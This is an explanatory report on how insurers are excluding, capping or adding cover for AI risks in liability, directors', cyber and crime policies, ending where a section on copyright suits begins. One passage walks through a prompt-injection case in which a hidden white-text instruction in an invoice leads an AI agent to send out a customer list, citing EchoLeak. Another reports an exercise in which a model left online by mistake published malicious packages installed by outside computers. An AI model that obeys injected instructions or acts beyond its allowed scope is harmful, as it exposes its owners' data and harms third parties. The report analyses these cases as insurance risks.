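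South Carolina's version of the narrow reading is less favorable to the contractor. In *McPherson*, a man collided with a police car that an officer had used to block a fleeing prowler's path, and he sued the city of Charleston for training its officers badly. The city's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a car. The court adopted the narrow reading but still applied the exclusion, because the poor training was linked to the injury only through the officer's driving. By the same reasoning, the engineer's failure to spot the thin bolts is linked to the collapse only through the AI's mistake. The contractor would do better to stress the missing bolts, an error unrelated to the drawing.

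### The policyholder's replies

A policyholder facing a broad reading can cite the disagreement between courts as evidence that the phrase is ambiguous, which would count against the insurer. Montana's supreme court reasoned this way in 1999, and in 2000 it read a general liability exclusion against the insurer. The argument is much weaker in Florida and Pennsylvania, where courts have called the phrase unambiguous. Cover for a borderline claim may therefore depend mostly on which state's law governs the policy.

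ISO's other new endorsements offer some support for a narrow reading of the AI exclusion. The assault exclusion released alongside the AI forms expressly applies to negligence in hiring, training and supervising the attacker. The AI exclusion has no similar wording on failure to check a model's work. A policyholder can argue that ISO knew how to exclude careless supervision and chose not to here. *McPherson* limits this argument, since Charleston lost on poor training even though its policy had no such wording.

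Another reply is that the loss had several causes. In *Partridge*, a 1973 case about a hunter's pistol that went off in a moving vehicle, the Supreme Court of California held that an insurer cannot refuse cover just because an excluded risk was an additional cause. The homeowner's policy excluded injuries from the use of vehicles, but the owner's handling of the pistol was a separate cause that the policy covered. In the walkway claim, the missing bolts could likewise be a separate, covered cause. Not every state accepts this rule. When a claimant urged the Pennsylvania Superior Court to adopt it, the court ruled for the insurer.

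Insurers can try to block this reply with an anti-concurrent-causation clause, which excludes a loss even if a covered cause contributed to it. Most states enforce these clauses unless they conflict with state law, according to PropertyCasualty360's *What really caused that claim?* (2019). Zurich's war exclusion in the Mondelez case had such a clause, but ISO's AI endorsements do not. An insurer that wanted to be sure of excluding the walkway claim could add one.

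Policyholders can also argue that a very broad reading of the exclusion would make their cover worthless. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a law firm blog post, notes that courts often refuse to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover a policy promises. As AI spreads through marketing, logistics and customer service, almost any claim could have some remote link to it. For the roofing company, the argument looks weak at present because most of its likely claims, such as a dropped tile or a damaged gutter, have nothing to do with AI. It is stronger for a company whose only product is a chatbot, although its insurer might reply that both sides understood exactly what they were excluding.

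Policyholder Pulse notes that if an exclusion defeats only part of a claim, the insurer may still have to defend the whole suit. If the roofer also repeated the accusation to customers by phone, that part of the rival's suit would have no connection with AI. The rival might not mention AI in the complaint, since it has no particular reason to know or care how the roofer edited the post.

Crawford and Policyholder Pulse both treat the new exclusions as evidence that older policies cover AI, since insurers would otherwise not have needed them. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because insurers also add exclusions to avoid paying lawyers to dispute claims they never thought were covered. The older policy's own wording matters more, and for injuries it usually favours the policyholder anyway.

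### How widely insurers use the forms

George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, according to the Big “I”. Testudo was about to sell cover for the excluded losses. As of July 2026, Lam still did not know how many insurers were using the exclusions, Insurance Journal reports.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the most detailed count. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Insurers began filing the exclusions in August 2025, a month after ISO published the forms, and the monthly number peaked at 413 in February 2026.

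The 2,369 records are filings with state regulators, so they do not show how many policies contain an exclusion. An insurer that files one exclusion in 30 states presumably creates 30 records. If every insurer had filed in all 50 places, the total would represent about 47 nationwide filings. A single record could lead to an exclusion on thousands of policies, or on none. The total includes filings for umbrella, package, and errors and omissions policies as well as general liability. It probably misses many exclusions from surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks and generally don't have to file their wording.

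In September the same trade publication ran a more dramatic headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). The article cites the same 2,369 records as evidence that the exclusions are spreading, but those records do not establish the headline's claim. The claim may well be true, given that Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the large insurers that had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April. Gallagher gives no number but offers more direct evidence, telling construction clients that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies.

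Insurers often file wording they have no immediate plan to use. The Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such a form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer might add only to its riskiest customers' policies. The article summarises an analysis by Insuraviews, which tracks filings, of more than 40,000 forms filed between 1 January and 21 April. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone accounted for almost 28%. The large totals therefore reflect decisions by a fairly small number of companies, many of which copied or adapted ISO's language, rather than thousands of independent judgments that AI is too dangerous to insure.

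Insuraviews also found about 40% of the AI exclusions in umbrella and excess insurance, roughly the same share as for exclusions of all kinds (about 5,500 of 13,900 filings in the article's breakdown). Its presenters concluded that insurers were protecting their top layers first, but excess insurers were filing many exclusions in general, for everything from industrial chemicals to human trafficking. The AI share therefore doesn't suggest a particular fear of enormous AI losses.

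Competition may also slow the spread of the forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make a policy less attractive now that nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. McMullin still expects some version of an AI exclusion to spread rapidly through most types of insurance.

### No court ruling yet

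No court appears to have interpreted ISO's AI wording as of early December 2026. In July McMullin knew of no leading case on how courts would read AI exclusions, and Lyons still describes the disputes as coming. *Insurer Lessons From 1st Wave Of GenAI Coverage Rulings* (Polster and Lentini, 2026) opens with a March ruling that required the health insurer UnitedHealth to hand over evidence in a lawsuit about its own conduct, but that ruling did not interpret an AI exclusion.

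The delay is unsurprising. Before a court can rule on CG 40 47, an insurer has to attach it to a policy, someone has to be injured while that policy is in force, and the victim has to sue. The insurer must then refuse to pay, and the policyholder must challenge the refusal. Merck waited almost six years after the NotPetya attack for its appeal ruling.

McMullin expects the first disputes to involve errors and omissions or directors' and officers' insurance. Those policies are usually claims-made, so a new exclusion can affect them straight away. The first ruling may therefore concern one of the broader exclusions in those policies, such as the insurer W. R. Berkley's, which is not limited to generative AI. That ruling could still affect ISO's forms, because both use the phrase "arising out of".

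## Berkley's absolute exclusion and the filings with state regulators

W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has written an AI exclusion that it calls "absolute" (form PC 51380). The exclusion is much broader than ISO's and applies to every kind of AI. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it is meant for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability insurance, all of which pay for financial losses. Fiduciary insurance covers the people who manage a company's pension or benefit plan if employees accuse them of mismanaging it.

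### The wording

Berkley's exclusion, PC 51380, removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" AI. Most courts already read "arising out of" broadly. In a state that reads it narrowly, Berkley could argue that "based upon" and "attributable to" must widen the exclusion.

The central clause excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, so it applies to companies that make AI as well as those that buy it. The most contentious word is "alleged". Suppose a client accuses a consultant of using AI to write a market study, and the consultant, who wrote every word himself, settles for $200,000 to avoid a trial. Berkley's wording may exclude the claim because of the accusation alone, while ISO's requires the claim to arise from AI, which the consultant never used.

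*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this language extraordinarily broad and warns that a plaintiff need only assert AI involvement, "however weakly", for the exclusion to apply. This slightly overstates the exclusion's reach, because the claim must still be based on the alleged AI use or arise from it. A passing mention of chatbots in a suit about a missed deadline should not trigger the exclusion. Exclusions that cover mere allegations are also not new. The pollution exclusion in the standard general liability policy applies to "actual, alleged or threatened" releases.

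Berkley's form then lists particular activities, which Insurance Journal, Policyholder Pulse and CSIS describe between them:

- Creating or distributing content with AI. A consultant sends a client a report containing figures that a chatbot invented.
- Failing to identify content that somebody else made with AI. An accountant approves a forged invoice. The accountant can lose cover without ever having used AI.
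- The policyholder's policies and procedures on AI. Shareholders sue a board for letting staff use chatbots without any rules. ISO's form has no such wording on careless supervision.
- Breaching a legal duty concerning AI. An employer fails to give job applicants a legally required notice that software will screen them.
- Products or services "incorporating" AI. A payroll program has an AI help assistant, but its ordinary tax table is wrong. Read literally, the clause could exclude the client's claim even though the assistant had nothing to do with the error. The payroll company would answer that the clause only gives examples of AI use, so the AI must have played some part.
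- Statements about AI. Investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do.

The exclusion applies to one "Coverage Part" at a time. Insurance Journal's *Berkley Launches Private Company Primary Management Liability Policy* (2019) describes a package in which the buyer chooses separate parts for directors' liability, fiduciary liability and employment practices. The employment practices part covers claims by staff or applicants over matters such as discrimination. If Berkley attached the exclusion only to the directors' part, the buyer would still have cover under the employment part for claims over a biased hiring tool.

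### What it removes that ISO's form leaves

ISO's form doesn't affect the $1.2 million claim against the water heater retailer whose chatbot promised 300 buyers a nonexistent rebate, because general liability insurance never covered it. But if Berkley's PC 51380 were attached to the retailer's errors and omissions policy, the retailer would lose its best hope of cover and almost certainly have to pay the full sum.

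The two forms amend different policies, so a fairer test of their wording is to imagine each one in the same policies. Consider a recruitment agency that holds all three types of insurance Berkley had in mind:

| Claim against the agency or its managers | ISO's wording | Berkley's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Software that only scores applicants ranks the best one last, and the client sues | Probably covered | Excluded |
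| Pension managers rely on a model that forecasts share prices, and employees sue | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Directors tell investors that AI matches applicants to jobs, when clerks do it by hand | Probably covered | Excluded |
| An applicant forges a reference with a chatbot, and the client who hires them sues | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| The agency forgets to arrange an interview, and the client sues | Covered | Covered |

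The first two claims involve AI that creates no content. The third involves no AI, so the investors' loss can hardly arise out of generative AI, but Berkley's clause on statements still applies.

Real lawsuits resemble these examples. Policyholder Pulse cites *D'Agostino v. Innodata*, in which investors accuse the company of misleading them about its AI, and *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over alleged discrimination by software that employers use to screen applicants. Alana McMullin, the Lathrop GPM lawyer, told Insurance Journal that most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. An exclusion in directors' or professional policies is therefore likely to affect more of today's lawsuits than one limited to injuries and damaged property.

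The exclusion also departs from how insurers treated cyber risk. The London market's model clauses for the main class of directors' and officers' insurance still cover that risk, and running a company's AI projects seems just as ordinary a risk for a director.

### The Financial Times report

Berkley's form became widely known on 23 November 2025, when the Financial Times published *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*. The newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had recently asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liability for AI tools such as chatbots and agents.

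The three companies' intentions were less clear than the headline suggested. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that events leading to claims would "likely increase over time". But it told the newspaper, of the exclusions, that it "has no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Approval would only let AIG use them later. PYMNTS reports Berkley's proposed wording but no timetable, and Insurance Journal could not reach Berkley for comment in July 2026. PYMNTS gives no statement from Great American.

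A fourth insurer, Mosaic, covers some software that uses AI but has declined to cover risks from large language models like the one behind ChatGPT. Dennis Bertram, its head of cyber insurance for Europe, said of AI, "It's too much of a black box." A refusal to sell is stronger evidence of an insurer's view than a filing, because Mosaic gives up premium that AIG's filing has not required it to give up.

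Rosanes reports that Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway were among the companies that followed. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions during the year. However, insurers file exclusions for all sorts of risks. Exclusions made up 38% of the forms in the Insuraviews analysis that the Big “I” summarised, twice the share of forms that extended cover.

### Wolf River Electric and Air Canada

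Insurers cited recent lawsuits as evidence of the danger, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which gives two examples.

In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had never been such a lawsuit. Wolf River sued Google for defamation on 11 March 2025, blaming Google's AI for the false statements, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

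The Decoder puts the claim at $110 million or more. A letter that came with the complaint put the company's damages for 2024 at $24.7 million, less than a quarter of that total, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court, according to Mealey's *Google’s Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). No court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether Google defamed the company. Google is also fighting a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, which a judge declined to dismiss in July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

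In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot told a passenger about a discount that did not exist. CSIS puts the loss at only 812 Canadian dollars.

Ordinary business insurance would probably not have paid for either loss. The standard general liability policy already excludes defamation by internet search providers, so Google would need specialist media insurance or have to cover the loss itself. Air Canada's loss would fall far below any airline's retention. The tribunal's reasoning is more worrying for insurers than the award, because the same mistake repeated to 10,000 passengers would cost over 8 million dollars.

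### How states review policy wording

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. An admitted insurer, meaning one licensed in the state, generally has to file its policy wording with the state's insurance department. Some states must approve the wording before the insurer can use it. Others let the insurer use it immediately after filing, or file it shortly after first use. Many states relax the rules for policies sold to large companies.

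A state insurance department typically checks whether policy wording is misleading, unclear or contrary to state law. It does not usually decide whether businesses ought to have cover for a particular risk, so it could approve a clearly written AI exclusion even if its staff thought the exclusion was a bad idea.

Surplus lines insurers are exempt from most of this review, and states let them tailor their policy wording. They can therefore attach an AI exclusion as broad as Berkley's without leaving any public record. They usually take customers whom admitted insurers have turned down. These customers normally give up the protection of the state's guaranty fund, which pays claims if an admitted insurer goes bankrupt.

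Minnesota, Wolf River's home state, is the only state with no AI exclusion in the count of filings that Rosanes reports. Surplus lines insurers may well be using such exclusions there, however.

### The 80% approval rate

In April 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* names two of the insurers in its title. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds Travelers and says the requests concerned general liability policies. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, and some exclusions took effect as early as January.

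CSIS calls the approvals a regulatory milestone that will probably matter more than most of the year's AI legislation. The 80% approval rate is hard to interpret without the usual rate for commercial exclusions. If regulators usually approve 90% of them, 80% would suggest unusual resistance to AI exclusions. Like the count of filing records, the rate can also include the same form many times.

Still, the approvals show that regulators are not a serious obstacle. An insurer can exclude AI from its general liability policies in much of the country, and its main reason to hesitate is that customers might choose another insurer.

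### Is excluding AI justified?

The insurers' best argument is that they have been covering AI without charging for it. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, partly because insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI. Lyons adds that insurers have little loss history on which to base a price.

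Evidence of a surge in claims is weaker. CSIS and Insurance Journal both report that US lawsuits involving AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, or nearly elevenfold, but neither article gives the starting number. CSIS attributes the figure to Testudo, which sells AI insurance, and describes it as a cumulative count, which can only rise.

CSIS also argues that AI losses are too varied to price. It compares Air Canada's $812 with a $25 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup, Wolf River's $110 million claim and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and attributes all four to a system confidently generating false content. That description fits only Air Canada and Wolf River. Criminals deceived Arup's staff, and Anthropic's settlement concerned copyright. The four losses would also fall under different types of insurance, and the $110 million is an amount Wolf River is seeking from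 Google, which Google has not lost. The comparison shows that "AI losses" is too broad a category to price, which is a reason for insurers to divide it up rather than exclude all of it.

Another CSIS figure needs similar care, because each type of insurance covers only some risks. CSIS cites a Geneva Association table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 count as excluded, and CSIS calls the table a picture of the industry's retreat. A table of ordinary business risks would also show many gaps, since a crime policy, for example, does not cover injuries from a fall.

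The critics' main complaint is that insurers could be encouraging better risk management instead of excluding AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives only its authors' views, proposes that insurers make cover conditional on good practice. A company might have to test its models for bias, document them and plan for incidents, and it would pay a lower premium for doing this well. Cyber insurers already send applicants long questionnaires about their security. CSIS says insurers are now "regulating by withdrawal" and makes the same case from history. It notes that fire insurers founded the body that drafts US fire codes and that car insurers paid for crash tests.

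This would work only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones. Otherwise, a questionnaire mostly rewards companies that are good at answering it. The two critics disagree about the precedent of cyber insurance. The OECD.AI piece credits it with improving security across the whole industry, whereas CSIS says that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed the means to verify what customers told them. CSIS is probably right to treat verification as the central problem.

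The OECD.AI paper also cites the 2008 financial crisis, when insurers lost heavily on guarantees for mortgage products they could not assess. It concludes that the insurers should have demanded more transparency, but an underwriter could just as easily conclude that they should have refused to sell the guarantees.

CSIS's warning that uninsurable activities are "effectively prohibited" for many businesses seems too strong for AI. A customer may refuse to hire a contractor with no liability insurance, but an AI exclusion leaves the rest of the policy in place. The contractor can still show a certificate of insurance and may go on using AI without realising that this use is no longer covered. The more likely harm is that injured people will sue companies that cannot pay.

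Insurers can reasonably hesitate to cover a new kind of machine error because they lack a loss history for it. That is a poor reason to exclude directors' misleading statements about AI, because insurers have decades of experience with suits by disappointed investors, and a false claim about software costs shareholders money in much the same way as a false claim about a drug or a mine. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh expects a broad exclusion to create "real confusion and uncertainty" and wants a more nuanced approach.

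An insurer that excludes AI from one policy can still sell that cover on conditions, and CSIS notes that underwriters at the insurer Beazley already ask customers how they manage their AI. Small firms have fewer options. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from an admitted insurer to replace the AI cover contractors are losing, so a builder who manages AI carefully has no such policy to earn a discount on.

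## Cyber and crime policies: AI cover added, capped or left unclear

Cyber insurers have mostly not copied the AI exclusions that are spreading through general liability and directors' insurance. Fenwick calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now, and finds that many insurers treat AI as an extension of familiar risks such as data breaches and fraud. The broker Willis Towers Watson explains in guidance on the website of Airmic, a British association of risk managers, that cyber policies generally cover attacks whatever tools the attacker uses.

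Cyber insurers have commercial reasons to cover AI-assisted attacks. Excluding every such attack would remove a growing part of what customers pay for, and each time an insurer relied on the exclusion, it would have to prove that the hacker had used AI.

*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, as saying that companies have unknowingly lost protection they assumed their liability or cyber policies provided. But Assured (2026), a British broker, wrote in April that there were no known cases of insurers denying cyber claims because AI was involved. Both have a commercial interest in the question, but a denied claim would be hard evidence of lost cyber cover, and Assured knew of none.

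### Endorsements that add AI events

In March 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition (2024) announced an endorsement that extends its policies' definition of a security failure or data breach to include an "AI security event", in which AI causes a computer system's security to fail. The endorsement also extends cover for funds transfer fraud to fraudulent instructions that criminals send using deepfakes or other AI.

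The first change may add little when a hacker breaks in with AI-written malware, since that already counts as a security failure. The second could matter a great deal if the older wording covered only fake emails. Neither change helps when a chatbot simply gives bad advice.

AXA XL (2024) followed in October with an endorsement for companies that develop their own generative AI models. It covers three risks:

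- Data poisoning, in which someone contaminates the training data. A saboteur might slip false repair instructions into the manuals a manufacturer uses to train its support chatbot.
- Infringement of usage rights, when the company negligently fails to get permission for material it trains on. The word "negligently" suggests that a company that knowingly used pirated material would have no cover.
- Liability under the European Union's AI Act.

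A business that just subscribes to somebody else's chatbot gains little from AXA XL's endorsement.

### Sublimits: new cover or a cut?

In July 2025 QBE (2025) announced cover for "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen credentials to run large language models at the victim's expense. The insurer pays the extra fees and the cost of retraining any compromised models. QBE also offered cover for fines, penalties and defence costs under new AI regulations.

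Nine months later the Financial Times presented such terms as restrictions. According to Life Insurance International's summary of the newspaper's report, a QBE policy with a $5 million limit would pay only about $250,000 for LLMjacking. The report put the AI sublimits at QBE and a second insurer, Beazley, at roughly 10% of the policy's value, although QBE's LLMjacking figure works out at 5%. According to the trade magazine Rough Notes, QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act up to 2.5% of the policy limit, or $125,000 on a $5 million policy. Beazley said its wording, which concerned regulatory breaches, was still in development and not in any active policy.

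A sublimit can reduce or add cover, depending on what the policy covered before. Suppose thieves run up $900,000 in model fees and the new sublimit is $250,000. The company is $650,000 worse off if the old policy would have paid in full, but $250,000 better off if it would have paid nothing. Assured argues that most cyber policies do not explicitly cover LLMjacking, which supports the second case. Brokers and lawyers who advise policyholders fear that insurers will later apply these sublimits to other AI losses.

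QBE says that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses fall fully within the core policy. If the thieves also copied customer records, the cost of that breach should therefore count against the $5 million limit, and only the fees against the $250,000.

Many other insurers have not changed their policy wording, so cover depends on phrases they wrote before AI agents existed, such as "unauthorized access" to a computer system in cyber insurance. In crime insurance, Leung and colleagues find it unsettled whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication.

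### The Arup fraud

In 2024, criminals cloned the image and voice of the chief financial officer of Arup, an engineering firm, for a video conference and stole $25 million through a transfer in Hong Kong. An insurer could classify such a loss as a computer intrusion, a voluntary payment or social engineering (theft by tricking a person).

Suppose a company with the same loss has two policies. Its $10 million crime policy covers computer fraud but excludes money that staff hand over voluntarily. Its $10 million cyber policy has a $250,000 sublimit for social engineering. Ignoring retentions, the company would receive:

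| What the fraud counts as | Payment | Loss the company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | $10 million | $15 million |
| Voluntary transfer | Nothing | $25 million |
| Social engineering | $250,000 | $24.75 million |

The company would find it hard to argue that the fraud was a computer intrusion if the criminals only appeared on a video call, because the computers worked normally and the bank received a genuine order from someone entitled to give it. The argument is stronger if the criminals first broke into a mailbox to learn how the company approves payments, but the insurer could still reply that the deception, rather than the break-in, caused the loss.

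The insurer would argue that the employee meant to send the money. The company would reply that consent obtained by fraud is not voluntary. The company's argument may fail, because an exclusion for voluntary payments has little purpose unless it applies to people who were tricked into paying.

Social engineering is the most natural description of this loss, and in this example its sublimit covers 1% of the total. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) warns that many organisations discover only after a loss that their multimillion-dollar cyber tower covers this kind of fraud up to a fraction of its limit. It also advises policyholders to check that the definition of a fraudulent instruction includes video and voice as well as email. If it doesn't, the company might not even get the $250,000. Coalition's 2024 endorsement solves the definition problem, but a buyer would still need a much higher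 sublimit.

Coalition has since added a Deepfake Response Endorsement, which addresses damage to reputation rather than theft. SiliconANGLE's *Coalition expands cyber insurance to cover deepfake-driven reputation attacks* (2025) gives the example of a fake video in which a chief executive makes inflammatory remarks. The endorsement includes forensic analysis, legal help with removing the video and crisis communications, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. Leung and colleagues point out that whether the insurer repays stolen money still depends on the crime or social engineering wording. A company could therefore buy deepfake cover and still have almost no insurance against a fraud like Arup's.

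AI makes little difference to this analysis. The company and its insurer would have had nearly the same dispute if a skilled impressionist had phoned the employee. Deepfakes make such frauds easier to carry out, but the large gap in cover comes from the low sublimit.

### When an AI agent obeys a hidden instruction

A company's AI agent processes invoices and can read incoming email, search the customer database and send messages. A criminal emails an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the customer list to an outside address, and the agent does so. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, is a real threat. Leung and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking on anything.

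The insurer can argue that there was no unauthorised access, because the criminal only sent an email, which anyone may do, and the agent opened a database that the company had allowed it to open. The company can reply that a thief who logs in with a stolen password also uses an account with valid permissions, and that access is still unauthorised.

The insurer's best reply is that a password thief controls the account, whereas this criminal only made a request. If a human clerk had sent the list in response to the same request, most people would say the criminal had tricked the clerk, not broken into a computer. The dispute therefore depends on whether the agent is more like a computer or a clerk. The company has the better case, because the agent is software and the criminal made it do something its owner never permitted. Even if a court found both readings reasonable, the ambiguity rule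 would usually favour the company.

How much the answer matters depends on what the agent does. If it leaks personal data, a policy that covers any unauthorised disclosure may pay without anyone settling the access question. If it deletes the database, nothing has leaked, so cover for restoring the data may depend entirely on whether a security failure occurred. If it pays a fake $400,000 invoice, the company would claim under its funds transfer fraud cover, but that may require a deceived employee, and no employee was deceived.

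*AI Coverage*, Coalition's list of example claims, places data theft by prompt injection under the insurer's cover for breach response costs. The list's examples of payment fraud all involve an employee. Coalition cautions that the list doesn't guarantee cover. The insurer Chubb advises brokers to ask whether a client's cyber policy responds to prompt injection, which suggests that cover varies between policies.

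Leung and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read untrusted material and communicate with outsiders. The invoice agent can do all three. Filters catch about 95% of known attack patterns, so a persistent attacker still has many chances to succeed, and they recommend removing one of the three abilities before relying on insurance. An underwriter could make that a condition of cover, but Leung and colleagues found no public product that appears to price this risk directly.

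An agent can also harm outsiders. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) describes a security exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to have no internet access while attacking a fictional company. A configuration error left it online. It published three versions of a malicious software package, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms scanning for such packages.

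Kenneally had asked a year earlier whether network security liability insurance would cover customers' lawsuits over unauthorised access by the policyholder's own AI agent. Such insurance often pays when a hacker uses a company's computers to attack others. If an AI agent goes rogue, there may be no hacker, and the insurer might argue that the company deployed the agent deliberately.

Cyber insurers' checks on their customers are not much help with such agents. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and told Hinton that in 329 of them no standard cyber control, such as software patching or multi-factor login, would have helped. The sample covers AI incidents in general, including invented legal citations, so it doesn't show how often cyber policies would fail to pay. But it suggests that an insurer could approve a company's security and still know little about its AI agents.

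### Insurers' response to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a technical preview of Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws at scale. Insurers first feared that many policyholders would claim at once (aggregation), according to Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*. George Grimshaw of Clear Group told the publication that if criminals got hold of the model, the frequency and severity of claims "can just shoot up massively".

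The reaction in policies and prices was much milder. Willis Towers Watson saw no evidence that Mythos had immediately changed either. Coalition's *After Mythos* called the model a real turning point but not the end of cyber insurability. Sclafane (2026) reports in *Mythos Myths* that Jim Williamson, an insurance chief executive, said in June that the media "tends to blow this stuff up". By October the head of JPMorgan was warning that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold, but cyber insurance prices were still falling, according to *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026).

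Falling prices are weak evidence that the danger is small. Lloyd's had already warned in May that competition was pushing cyber rates down too far. Insurers can also wait, because one that misjudges Mythos can raise its prices at the next renewal, usually within a year.

Waiting is riskier if attackers use one flaw against thousands of companies in the same month. Rough Notes reports that Chubb covers some AI-related losses but excludes incidents that cause "widespread" losses simultaneously, which partly protects it from such an attack.

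Whether insurers exclude AI-related losses seems to depend more on whether they meant to cover that kind of loss in the first place than on the danger. General liability insurers prepared exclusions for generative AI before they had much experience of claims, while cyber insurers continued to cover attacks by hackers who might soon have much better tools. If exclusions depended only on the danger, cyber policies should have been among the first to get them.

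### RAND's finding of a divided market

On 16 September 2026 the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, published a study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of insurers' state filings, AI incidents, lawsuits and state laws. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) recounts that the study divides insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them and those whose policies are silent, which is the largest group. One insurer can belong to different groups for different types of policy. RAND concludes that silence keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely.

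The size of the silent group is uncertain because RAND inferred it by elimination and state filings omit most surplus lines policies. Coalition publicised its 2024 endorsement for surplus lines policies, but an insurer that made a similar change without publicising it could be mistaken for silent.

RAND also found that 599 (84%) of 713 public incidents involving generative AI concerned misinformation and deepfakes, while 150 (60%) of 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Many of the incidents would not have led to an insurance claim, since a fake video of a politician may not cost any business money. But lawsuit counts also leave out losses like Arup's, because a company that loses money to unknown thieves usually has nobody to sue and turns to its own insurer.

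Even insurers that discuss these losses can be vague about which policies cover them. A week after RAND's study, AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four AI scenarios, including a deepfake payment fraud and an outage at an AI provider. They wrote that each scenario engages different policies but did not specify which ones (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). The analytics firm CyberCube drew a grid of six kinds of AI event against 11 types of policy, but left all 66 squares blank for each insurer to mark as covered, excluded, or silent or unclear (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*).

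## OpenAI's reported cover and its plan to insure itself

Businesses that use AI are mostly trying to find out whether their existing policies cover it. OpenAI reportedly has cover for AI risks but cannot buy nearly enough. On 8 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for "emerging AI risks" with help from the broker Aon. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits that could cost billions.

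### Who said what

The $300 million figure came from unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's policy, but another unnamed person said the true figure was significantly lower. According to Dey's Reuters summary of the story, all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and neither the two AI companies nor Aon immediately responded to its request for comment.

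Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk and the only person named in Dey's summary, said that the insurance sector broadly lacks "enough capacity for (model) providers". He was describing the market and did not confirm anything about OpenAI's policy. Aon knows that market well, but it also earns fees from managing captives, one of the alternatives OpenAI was considering.

Other outlets left out some of the uncertainty when they repeated the story. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* puts the cover at about $300 million and doesn't mention the dispute. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentions the dispute but calls Aon the insurer. Aon is a broker, which arranges cover but doesn't pay claims, so it is not publicly known who would pay OpenAI's.

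It is also unclear whether the $300 million is the limit of one specialist policy or the total of several towers. If legal fees count against that amount, a company fighting dozens of lawsuits could spend much of its cover on lawyers.

### The copyright suits

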